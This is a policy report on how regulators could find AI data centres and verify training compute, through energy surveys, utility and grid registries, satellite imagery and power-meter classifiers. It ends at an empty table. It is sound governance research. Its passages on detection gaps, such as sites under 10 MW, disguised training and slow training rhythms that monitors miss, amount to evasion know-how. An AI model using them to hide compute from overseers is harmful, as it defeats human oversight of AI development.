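A compute threshold applies to a model, so it doesn't give regulators a list of places where a developer could train one. Energy officials have begun to compile such lists for their own purposes. The EU has collected annual returns from data centres since 2024, and Texas surveyed its data-centre projects this year. The United States has no national count yet, and the EIA, its energy statistics agency, says no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centres use.

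### The planned American survey

The EIA's earlier attempts went badly. In a pilot study, the agency approached 50 data centres and received nine responses (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2024 it used emergency authority to start a survey of cryptocurrency mines, which are data centres that earn digital currency by performing calculations. Reuters reports that the agency halted the survey after two mining companies sued, claiming that it was rushed and invasive. A federal agency normally has to complete a months-long approval process before collecting information from companies, and the lawsuit probably made the EIA more careful to follow it.

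The pilots that began in March 2026 were voluntary. The Energy Information Administration's *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (2026) says the agency identified 196 companies operating in Texas, Washington State, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It used online forms in the two states and interviewed companies in person in the Virginia and DC area. Each company was asked about only one data centre in its region, so the pilots could not have produced a regional total even if every company had taken part.

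They were meant to find out which questions companies could answer. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren in April, the Energy Information Administration (2026) listed annual electricity consumption, power generated on site, the type of data centre, its floor area and year of construction, PUE and server metrics. The agency planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by the end of September. As of late November, Voltgrid News had found no published results.

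On 27 November, the EIA proposed Form EIA-872, the national survey of sites with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a site can be a clearly separate part of a larger building, or a campus whose buildings share power and cooling. The EIA estimates that the survey would take its 1,400 respondents 12,200 hours a year in total, or almost nine hours each. It is taking comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to run the survey later that year, covering 2026. A site that opened in January 2027 would therefore first appear in the 2028 survey.

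Companies may not have to answer the survey. Voltgrid News reports that the official notice does not say that answering is mandatory or list the questions. But the agency's April letter described the pilots as a step towards a "nationwide mandatory survey", and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) argues that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand such data, so a mandatory survey seems likely. It would also be much more useful, since a voluntary survey with the early pilot's response rate would get answers from only about 250 of the 1,400 surveyed.

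The plan to publish only aggregate figures rests on a 2018 law on confidential statistics. Under the law, an agency that has collected data under the law's pledge of confidentiality may also use them only for statistics, unless the respondent consents. A safety regulator therefore could not get one company's return from the EIA to check a developer's statements about its training. This restriction probably makes companies more willing to answer honestly, so removing it could make the statistics worse.

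Some people want the survey to go further. Warren and other senators asked for hourly and peak consumption as well as annual totals, and for a comparison between the energy use of AI servers and that of general cloud computing. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for reporting that separates training from inference. The senators' request would be easier to meet, because an operator can usually tell an AI server from an ordinary one by its chips. A company that rents out space may not know whether its customer is training a model or running one, so the customer would have to keep a record and share it. The same chips may also do both on the same day.

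### What utilities will have to report

A new law addresses the problem through the companies that sell electricity. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*. The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, as The Post Millennial's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act signed by Trump* also reports. Most of the law is about permits for construction projects, but it also makes data centres pay more of the cost of serving them.

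One provision would require utilities to report their sales to data centres separately, according to a Senate fact sheet cited by Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. 商傳媒, which relies on an account by the legal news service JD Supra, says the law requires the EIA to change Form 861 for this purpose. Form 861 is the annual survey of utilities' sales, and it has had no separate category for data centres. The Institute for Energy Research's *Permitting Reform Is Passed with Votes of Both Democrats and Republicans* instead describes the provision as an instruction to the EIA to collect data from large computing sites. If the fact sheet is right, utilities will fill in the form, and the EIA will still need a separate survey to collect data from operators.

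The figures will depend on what counts as a data centre. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes the definition in the version of the bill that senators released in September. It covered a customer, or a group of customers at the same location, whose main purpose is to house equipment for computing, networking or storing data. It left out equipment that supports another business, such as a server room in a car factory. The definition may have changed since, because Congress changed other parts of the bill before passing it. For example, the September version gave federal regulators 270 days to revise their policy on transmission prices, according to Legal 500, while the final law gives them 90, according to Coin Insider.

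Separate figures for sales to data centres would replace some of the current estimates. For example, the share of Dominion Energy's Virginia sales that goes to data centres would become an official statistic that researchers could compare with other utilities' figures. The EIA publishes Form 861 results for individual utilities, so the figure for a small utility that serves one very large data centre might reveal that site's consumption unless the agency withheld it.

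Utilities' figures will still exclude electricity generated on site. The EIA asked about it in its pilots, and if it does the same in the national survey, the survey could supply the missing data. Officials could also compare the survey with the utilities' figures. If operators reported buying much less electricity than utilities reported selling to them, either one of the forms would be wrong or the definitions would differ.

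### Registries of large loads

Grid operators need to know about large customers before connecting them, because a sudden change in a big data centre's demand can disturb the supply to everyone else. An annual survey would provide this information much too late.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, has approved a proposal that requires utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads. The requirement applies in the territory of the grid operator PJM, according to 商傳媒. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical standards for the grid, has also proposed a standard for computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. That standard still needs FERC's approval.

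Congress has considered the same size limit for environmental reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would require annual reports from AI data centres with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. The Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, and could fine operators whose reports were more than six months late. The bill applies to connected groups of buildings, so a company could not avoid it by dividing a campus into smaller halls. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, but its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when their party will control the House.

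A 50 MW reporting threshold makes sense for the grid but is rather high for AI safety. The table shows how many H100s a site at each reporting threshold could power, and how long they would take to complete a run at 40 per cent utilisation. It uses the power figures from the earlier conversion.

| Reporting threshold | H100s | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kW of IT equipment (EU) | 390 | 2 years | 20 years |
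| 1 MW of IT equipment (planned US survey) | 780 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 50 MW in total (registries) | 36,000 | 8 days | 80 days |

A site just below 50 MW could therefore exceed California's and New York's compute threshold in less than three months, or in about 46 days with the newer chips in the earlier example. The planned survey would cover any single site that could complete such a run in a reasonable time. The registries would still cover the largest known runs from 2025, which each drew more than 100 MW.

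A registry that relies on utilities can also miss sites much larger than 50 MW. Meta's off-grid Ohio campus, for example, would have no grid connection for a utility to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants large loads to register themselves under the reliability rules. That could help with such sites only if the rules also covered facilities that never use the grid.

### Texas

Texas has gone furthest in questioning data-centre developers. At Governor Greg Abbott's direction, the grid operator ERCOT began auditing energy and water use at more than 400 data-centre projects this year. ERCOT asked more than 250 questions, including some about the resources each project would need, its effects on the surrounding community and any tax breaks it received. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* reports that 95 per cent of the projects responded.

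That response rate is high compared with the nine out of 50 in the EIA's early pilot, but the companies in Texas had more reason to cooperate. The governor had ordered the audit, many of the projects need ERCOT to connect them, and the state had paused grid connections in August. A national statistics agency has no such influence over a company's plans, which is another reason to doubt that a voluntary federal survey would work.

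Few developers want the public to see their answers. ERCOT originally promised to publish only an aggregate report, then asked developers for permission to release individual figures for energy and water use, noise and location. By 3 December only six projects, or at most 1.5 per cent, had indicated they might agree. ERCOT's senior vice president, Chad Seely, thought many were worried about revealing their exact coordinates, so ERCOT will ask for the county instead. ERCOT refused to let companies choose which of the other items to publish.

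The six projects cannot represent the rest, because companies that volunteer are likely to be those with the least to hide or the most to gain from good publicity. Courtney Hjaltman, one of the state's utility commissioners, encouraged other companies to join by saying it would show they were good neighbours before the legislature meets. State regulators will not publish a list of the projects that decline, which reduces the pressure to take part.

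ERCOT plans to complete the audit by 10 December and present the findings to the state's utility commission on 17 December. Individual answers will follow in January for companies that agree to their release. The aggregate results could still be very useful if they show how many of the projects have land, equipment and financing, because that would help show how heavily to discount ERCOT's connection queue. They may also influence what the state does next. Legislators have already filed several bills on data centres, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium when she takes office.

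The August pause has had no obvious effect on national forecasts of electricity demand. In January the EIA expected American electricity use to grow by 1 per cent in 2026 and 3 per cent in 2027, according to Rigzone. By September it expected growth of 2 per cent in both years (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). The faster growth now forecast for 2026 offsets the slower growth in 2027, so both forecasts put electricity use in 2027 about 4 per cent above its 2025 level.

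National percentages are too coarse to rule out an effect in Texas. If the pause kept 2 GW of data centres from running for a year, national electricity use would fall by 17.5 TWh, or about 0.4 per cent. Rounding, a mild summer or a busy year for factories could hide a change of that size. A better test would compare forecasts for ERCOT alone, made before and after the pause with the same weather and economic assumptions.

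### The EU's annual returns

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centres whose installed IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW, half the threshold in the American proposal. It exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. Operators filed their first reports in September 2024, and have since had to file by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year.

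Under a regulation the Commission adopted in 2024, operators must name the data centre and its owner, give its location and floor area, and say whether it serves one company or rents space to several. They must report the installed IT power, the site's total energy use and the part that goes to IT equipment. They must also report on water, renewable energy, reused waste heat, data traffic, and the capacity of the site's servers and storage. The Commission calculates four ratios from these figures, including PUE.

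The totals are more useful than the ratios for estimating how much computing a site can do. If a site reports 20 MW of installed IT power and 88,000 MWh of IT energy for the year, its equipment ran at half its rated power on average. If it reports 140,000 MWh the next year with the same installed power, the average has risen to 80 per cent. The operator might have replaced conventional servers with AI servers, or the same servers might have become busier. An official who noticed the change could ask the operator which had happened.

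The directive requires operators to publish much of this information unless it is a trade or business secret. But the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential, and the public database shows only totals and averages. Treating a site's annual electricity use as secret in every case seems excessive, because the figure reveals little about how its customers use the computers. The case for secrecy is stronger for server capacity or for a site with a single customer, where a competitor could learn more.

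Europe's arrangement could still be more useful for AI safety than the American one. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which already holds the energy returns. If a provider told the AI Office that it had trained a model at a particular European site, officials could in principle check whether the site was large enough and had used enough electricity. They would need legal authority to use the returns for this, and the returns would not help with a model trained in the United States.

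### What a safety regulator could learn

A safety regulator that could read every individual return would have a good list of buildings, with their locations, owners, power capacities and annual electricity use. After a few years, it could see which sites were growing fastest. That would be a big improvement on company announcements and would help the regulator choose which operators to question.

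The list would often lack the name of the company using the chips. Many organisations rent space, equipment or services in a colocation data centre, which another company owns and runs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The owner, not the tenant, fills in the return. The same problem can arise at a site built for one AI developer. For example, a return for New Carlisle might show more than a gigawatt of capacity under Amazon's name without mentioning Anthropic.

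A site's power capacity also gives only a rough idea of its computing capacity. By the earlier conversions, 100 MW could supply about 73,000 H100s, or 50,000 newer chips with the computing power of 125,000 H100s. The EIA's pilots included questions about servers, and the final survey could narrow this range if it asked for the number and type of AI chips. A figure for server capacity that mixed AI chips with ordinary processors would be less helpful.

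None of these returns would show which model a tenant trained, how many operations the training took or when it began. A regulator could learn more by requiring the operators of sites above a certain size to name any tenant with more than, say, 10 MW of AI servers. Operators already bill these tenants, so they could supply a confidential list without inspecting anyone's computing. The regulator could then ask those tenants for their training records. This would work less well when a tenant was itself a cloud provider, which might divide the same 10 MW among hundreds of customers and change the division every hour.

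## Can outsiders find AI data centres and judge their size?

Anyone can look for AI data centres in public records and satellite images, without waiting for operators to report them. Epoch AI publishes a catalogue of 99 sites it has sized this way, which have a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 GW.

### Finding a site

The search for a data centre usually begins with written sources, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and commercial databases as its main leads. After press reports placed new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers searched satellite images of the county for recently cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre.

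From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or factory, so Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling equipment (rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof), a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, frequent images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when land was cleared. To count the fans on a cooling unit, researchers buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

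Permits give some details that the images don't show. Diesel generators and gas turbines normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Operators have often installed enough backup generators to carry a site's full load, so the generators' total capacity is a useful guide to the site's size. But the largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup than that. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and some local governments do not put permits online.

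Electricity records can help too. According to a May 2025 document cited by the data firm Cleanview, the Memphis utility was supplying 150 MW to xAI's first Colossus data centre and had a request for 150 MW more. Such records are less useful for the company's second site, Colossus 2, because a plant across the state line in Mississippi supplies it with power that doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

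### Colossus 2, from chillers to H100-equivalents

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing began in February 2025, and by 8 September the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough cooling for about 200 MW. By 19 October the gas turbines in Mississippi looked connected, and Epoch AI concluded that the first group of chips was running.

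To turn chillers into megawatts, Epoch AI uses a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Then

IT power = number of units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lights also give off heat.

The specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the prediction. Epoch AI's results have been more accurate than that. At a Google building in Omaha, it estimated that seven towers provided 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Where another estimate was available, the model's prediction was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But Epoch AI had used the same comparisons to adjust the model, so the model may be less accurate at a new site. Epoch AI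 expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For an estimate of 200 MW, that range is 143 to 280 MW.

Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

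SpaceX later gave better figures for Colossus 2 in the filing for its stock-market listing. The filing described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers and adds 14 per cent for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW. The estimate based on the chillers visible in September was about 16 per cent lower.

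The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which are about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each of these chips and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ for an H100. The cluster is therefore equivalent to about 278,000 H100s.

Without the filing, Epoch AI would have had to guess the type of chip from what the owner had recently bought. A wrong guess matters as much as an error in the power estimate. If the same 239 MW had supplied H100s, the site would have held only about 164,000 of them. Even with the right chip, a power estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of about 200,000 to 390,000 H100-equivalents.

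| Date | What Epoch AI observed | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | Chillers in place, turbines apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | First array of condensers working, second half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, generation for about 900 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The power figures in the table all follow from SpaceX's filing. The images showed when each stage was probably ready and whether the company's numbers were plausible. In June, for example, the visible cooling was about 10 per cent less than the filing implied, well within the model's error.

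Satellite images are also good for exposing large exaggerations. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's image showed cooling for only about 350 MW. Epoch AI's timeline lists just 239 MW of IT power in operation at that point.

The estimates go out of date quickly. In early November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked it second to New Carlisle. The catalogue now lists it at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which makes it the largest known site on both measures.

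Huawei's Horinger site is harder to assess because no comparable filing exists. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists coloured streaks from moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside among the evidence that a building is running. Epoch AI now estimates the site at 170 MW but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, so assuming it used Nvidia's latest chips would overstate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5. The timeline also gives the site only 42 MW in March 2026, which conflicts with an earlier estimate of 150 MW for February. Estimates can evidently depend more on which buildings are judged to be operating than on measurements of their fans.

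Other researchers may interpret the same satellite image differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its commercial model.

### How much has anyone found?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had located the data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That figure is out of date. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 44 per cent of global AI compute in September and 46 per cent on 3 December, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing capacity the world has.

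The increase suggests that the 15 per cent figure reflected how long Epoch AI had been looking more than what satellites can detect. Much of what its catalogue still lacks is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody is hiding. The catalogue concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least 100 MW when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. The size of some large sites is also hard to estimate. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

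It is easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78 per cent) to a particular company. These "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips would be different, since one of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100s.

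This tracing relies on sales data. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported spending on equipment. By this method, the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The 20.2 million total probably dates from about the same time, and the world has added much capacity since.

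Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents not traced to a company, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese buyers and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million is about the computing capacity of OpenAI's whole Stargate site in Abilene, so sales data alone cannot rule out a very large unknown site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges that the figures for China also leave out smuggled chips.

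Ownership also does not show who uses the chips. At Colossus 2, for example, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use some of SpaceXAI's chips. The two datasets are not fully independent. Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centres, so agreement between the datasets on xAI is not evidence that either is right.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

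Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They argue that a site of that size stands out because it needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, although its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

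A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but these pictures also show only the outside, and the aircraft need access to the airspace.

The direct evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed every site below. But only four sites were below 10 MW, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A method that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be somewhat lower. Koopmanschap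 and Barten accept that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

A search for data centres must also rule out other buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million ordinary buildings, someone would have to check 10,000 false leads.

Electricity records could narrow the list if utilities share them. Data centres tend to draw power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But at 10 MW, the same pattern could come from a paper mill, a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the EIA has identified in the United States. At 0.1 MW, a data centre is hard to pick out among millions of business customers, some of which run refrigerators or telephone equipment around the clock. Records and images work best together, since a plain-looking building with an unusually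 steady load would deserve a closer look.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and deliberate concealment would lower the odds of detection at every size.

### What a 10 MW limit means for the legal thresholds

By the earlier conversion from FLOP to megawatts, a 90-day run at California and New York's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 45 MW of H100s or 26 MW of newer chips. A site that size should be visible from space. A 90-day run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 2.6 to 4.5 MW, and satellite detection becomes unreliable at that size.

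The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to do a given amount of computation at 40 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak. The first column is for 10²⁴ FLOP. The strictest of the international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above that amount.

| Site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
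| 1,000 H100-equivalents (about 1 MW) | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 H100-equivalents (about 0.1 MW) | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, at least on training at a single site. They could not help to enforce a limit of 10²⁵, because a developer could reach it in less than ten months at a site that looks like a hotel from above. Nor could they help with a limit of 10²⁴, which a container of chips could exceed in the same time.

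Small sites are a greater problem for a ban than for the EU's current rules, because a ban has to deal with developers who have no intention of reporting anything. Most of the companies the EU rules cover are well known, and many rent chips in large data centres that have already been located.

No public catalogue is yet as complete as the method allows. Epoch AI's usual cutoff is 100 MW, about twice the size of a site that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days on H100s. Extending the catalogue down to 10 MW would mean checking many more buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which its authors thought was probably too low. Most of these were presumably not built for AI.

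Regulators will also need to find smaller data centres over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 45 MW for 90 days to train today would take 5 MW for 90 days in two years, even without better chips. A regulator that lowered its threshold to keep up would be looking for sites that satellites often miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger checks, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and measuring devices inside data centres.

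## Can a power meter show whether chips are training a model?

A power meter at a data centre can sometimes show whether its chips are training a model, because training makes electricity use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Satellite images can show how large the data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. Workload classification means inferring from measurements whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. Four studies from 2026 tested ways of doing this. Three used real chips, and the fourth simulated a whole data centre because operators do not publish detailed power measurements.

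### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips process different batches of data at the same time. The forward and backward passes keep each chip's arithmetic units busy and draw a lot of power. The chips then exchange results and wait for the slowest, so their power draw drops. After updating the weights, they start the next batch together.

This cycle often takes about a second but can take much longer. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. It also calculates that 100,000 H100s dropping from full power to idle would cut demand by about 67 MW.

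The swings are large because the chips work in sync. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on equipment that evens out power use, a large cluster's power use may fall by 80 to 95 per cent in a fraction of a second at the end of a cycle. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe the same effect at a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 chips. When one training job uses most of a site's chips, the power use of the whole site swings.

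*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that if a developer splits one job among several campuses, the campuses' power use follows the same cycle. A regulator with meters at each campus could in principle notice the match and link the sites.

When chips serve customers, their power use fluctuates without one dominant frequency. The software adds and removes requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. New prompts also arrive at irregular times, and each causes a short burst of heavy computation.

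### Measuring individual chips

Nvidia's chips continuously report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and other quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second on nine models of chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, and tested it on runs that were not used to build it.

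The classifier correctly judged whether a chip was training a model in 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows of readings. It wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the windows in which no training took place.

The 98.2 per cent figure is the accuracy on the pooled collection of runs, but a later paper by Gargiulo and Kulp presents it as the average accuracy on kinds of disguised training that were absent from the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari put that average at 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent if it includes disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. In one passage they call the 98.2 per cent figure a baseline without disguised work, but they count so many runs towards it that it must include most of their 421 disguised ones.

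In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second, rather than relying on the chip's own readings. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

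The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. During an update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw dips. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, which helped the classifier. An inspector who recorded only five seconds of a run that updates its weights every 20 seconds might miss the update. The very fast sampling seems to have mattered less, because accuracy hardly fell when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

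### Measuring a whole site

Fitting and maintaining a probe for every chip would be a huge amount of work at a site with hundreds of thousands of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore simulates a single meter for a whole facility. In the simulation, one large job takes 90 per cent of the power used for AI, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector must classify the large job as training or inference.

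The detector looks for a rhythm of between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second and follows it as it drifts. Real training runs speed up and slow down, for example when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. When the simulated operator did not try to hide the training, the detector flagged at least 96 per cent of five-minute windows with training and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those without it. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of training windows when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately.

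The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading should average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Suitable meters need not be specialised, but data centres' existing monitoring may be too slow. At Meta's site, the standard power readings for each rack are averaged over one second and logged only every few seconds. A billing meter that records hourly totals would not show the rhythm.

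Some real training runs would also fall outside the range of frequencies the detector searches. Each training step of DeepSeek-V3 took 19.9 seconds, or about 0.05 cycles a second. The detector would miss such a run unless something faster within each step revealed it. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, though the detector would then need to analyse longer stretches of data at a time.

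### Why one alarm proves little

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that was not training a model. If the alarms were independent of each other, only about 6 per cent of days would have none.

Suppose a regulator monitors 100 sites, one of which is secretly training a model. That site would set off about 276 alarms a day, and the other 99 would set off about 285 in total. An inspector who picked an alarm at random would find training about half the time.

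The inspector could do much better by counting alarms at each site. If an inspection required more than ten alarms in a day, a site that was not training would trigger an inspection about once in 5,000 days. The site that was training would normally pass ten alarms within the first hour.

Kimpson and colleagues pool the evidence in a way that works however long the regulator watches. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 innocent windows and find the share, p, that score at least as high. The window then receives the value

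1 / (2√p)

A window that looks more like training than 99 per cent of windows without training has a p of 0.01 and a value of 5, while one that looks more like training than half of them has a p of 0.5 and a value of 0.7. The detector multiplies the values of successive windows and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

At an innocent site, the values average 1, so the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. Two windows that rank above all 5,000 innocent ones would be enough to trigger an alarm, because each has a value of about 35 and their product is more than 1,200. Training that nobody tried to hide could therefore trigger an alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the method raised three false alarms.

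Both calculations assume that a false alarm in one window does not make another more likely in the next. This could easily be wrong at a real site. A job other than training could set off alarms for hours if its power use had a regular rhythm, and pooling those alarms would make the regulator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Pooling is even more important for measurements on individual chips. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, a chip that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A site with 10,000 such chips would set off nearly 900,000. A few kinds of work would probably cause most of them, so some chips would set off many alarms and others almost none. A regulator could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

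In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study had measured false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. The later studies provide figures, but only for test chips and a simulation.

### Checking what the operator has declared

A regulator could instead ask operators to declare what their chips do, then check for any other activity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November with a probe on one H200. Kimpson fitted the monitor only to recordings of permitted work, which covered reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, but not training.

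The detector nevertheless flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours, so the false-alarm result is weaker than it looks. The monitor measured only 28 minutes of undisguised, permitted inference. It raised no alarms in that time, but the statistical upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip.

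An alarm in this system signals undeclared computing, whether or not it is training. When the chip did unrelated, undeclared computing, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Such a monitor suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything, but it would be a nuisance at a cloud data centre whose customers change their work every hour.

The verifier also has to supervise the recording of permitted work and make sure it covers every kind of that work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor treated nearly all idle time as suspicious. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss training without raising any extra false alarms, so a monitor that raises no alarms may be failing to detect training. Inspectors can check for this by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it, although ordinary training did not expose every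 fault.

Recordings of permitted work need to cover several days. In a rough check, a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One flagged all the ordinary prompt processing as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the disguised runs. Both studies used the same type of chip and probe, so high accuracy in one set of tests evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy in another.

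### Who controls the readings?

The four studies differ in how far a regulator would have to trust the operator.

| Study | Source of the readings | Tested on | Main result | Who controls the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
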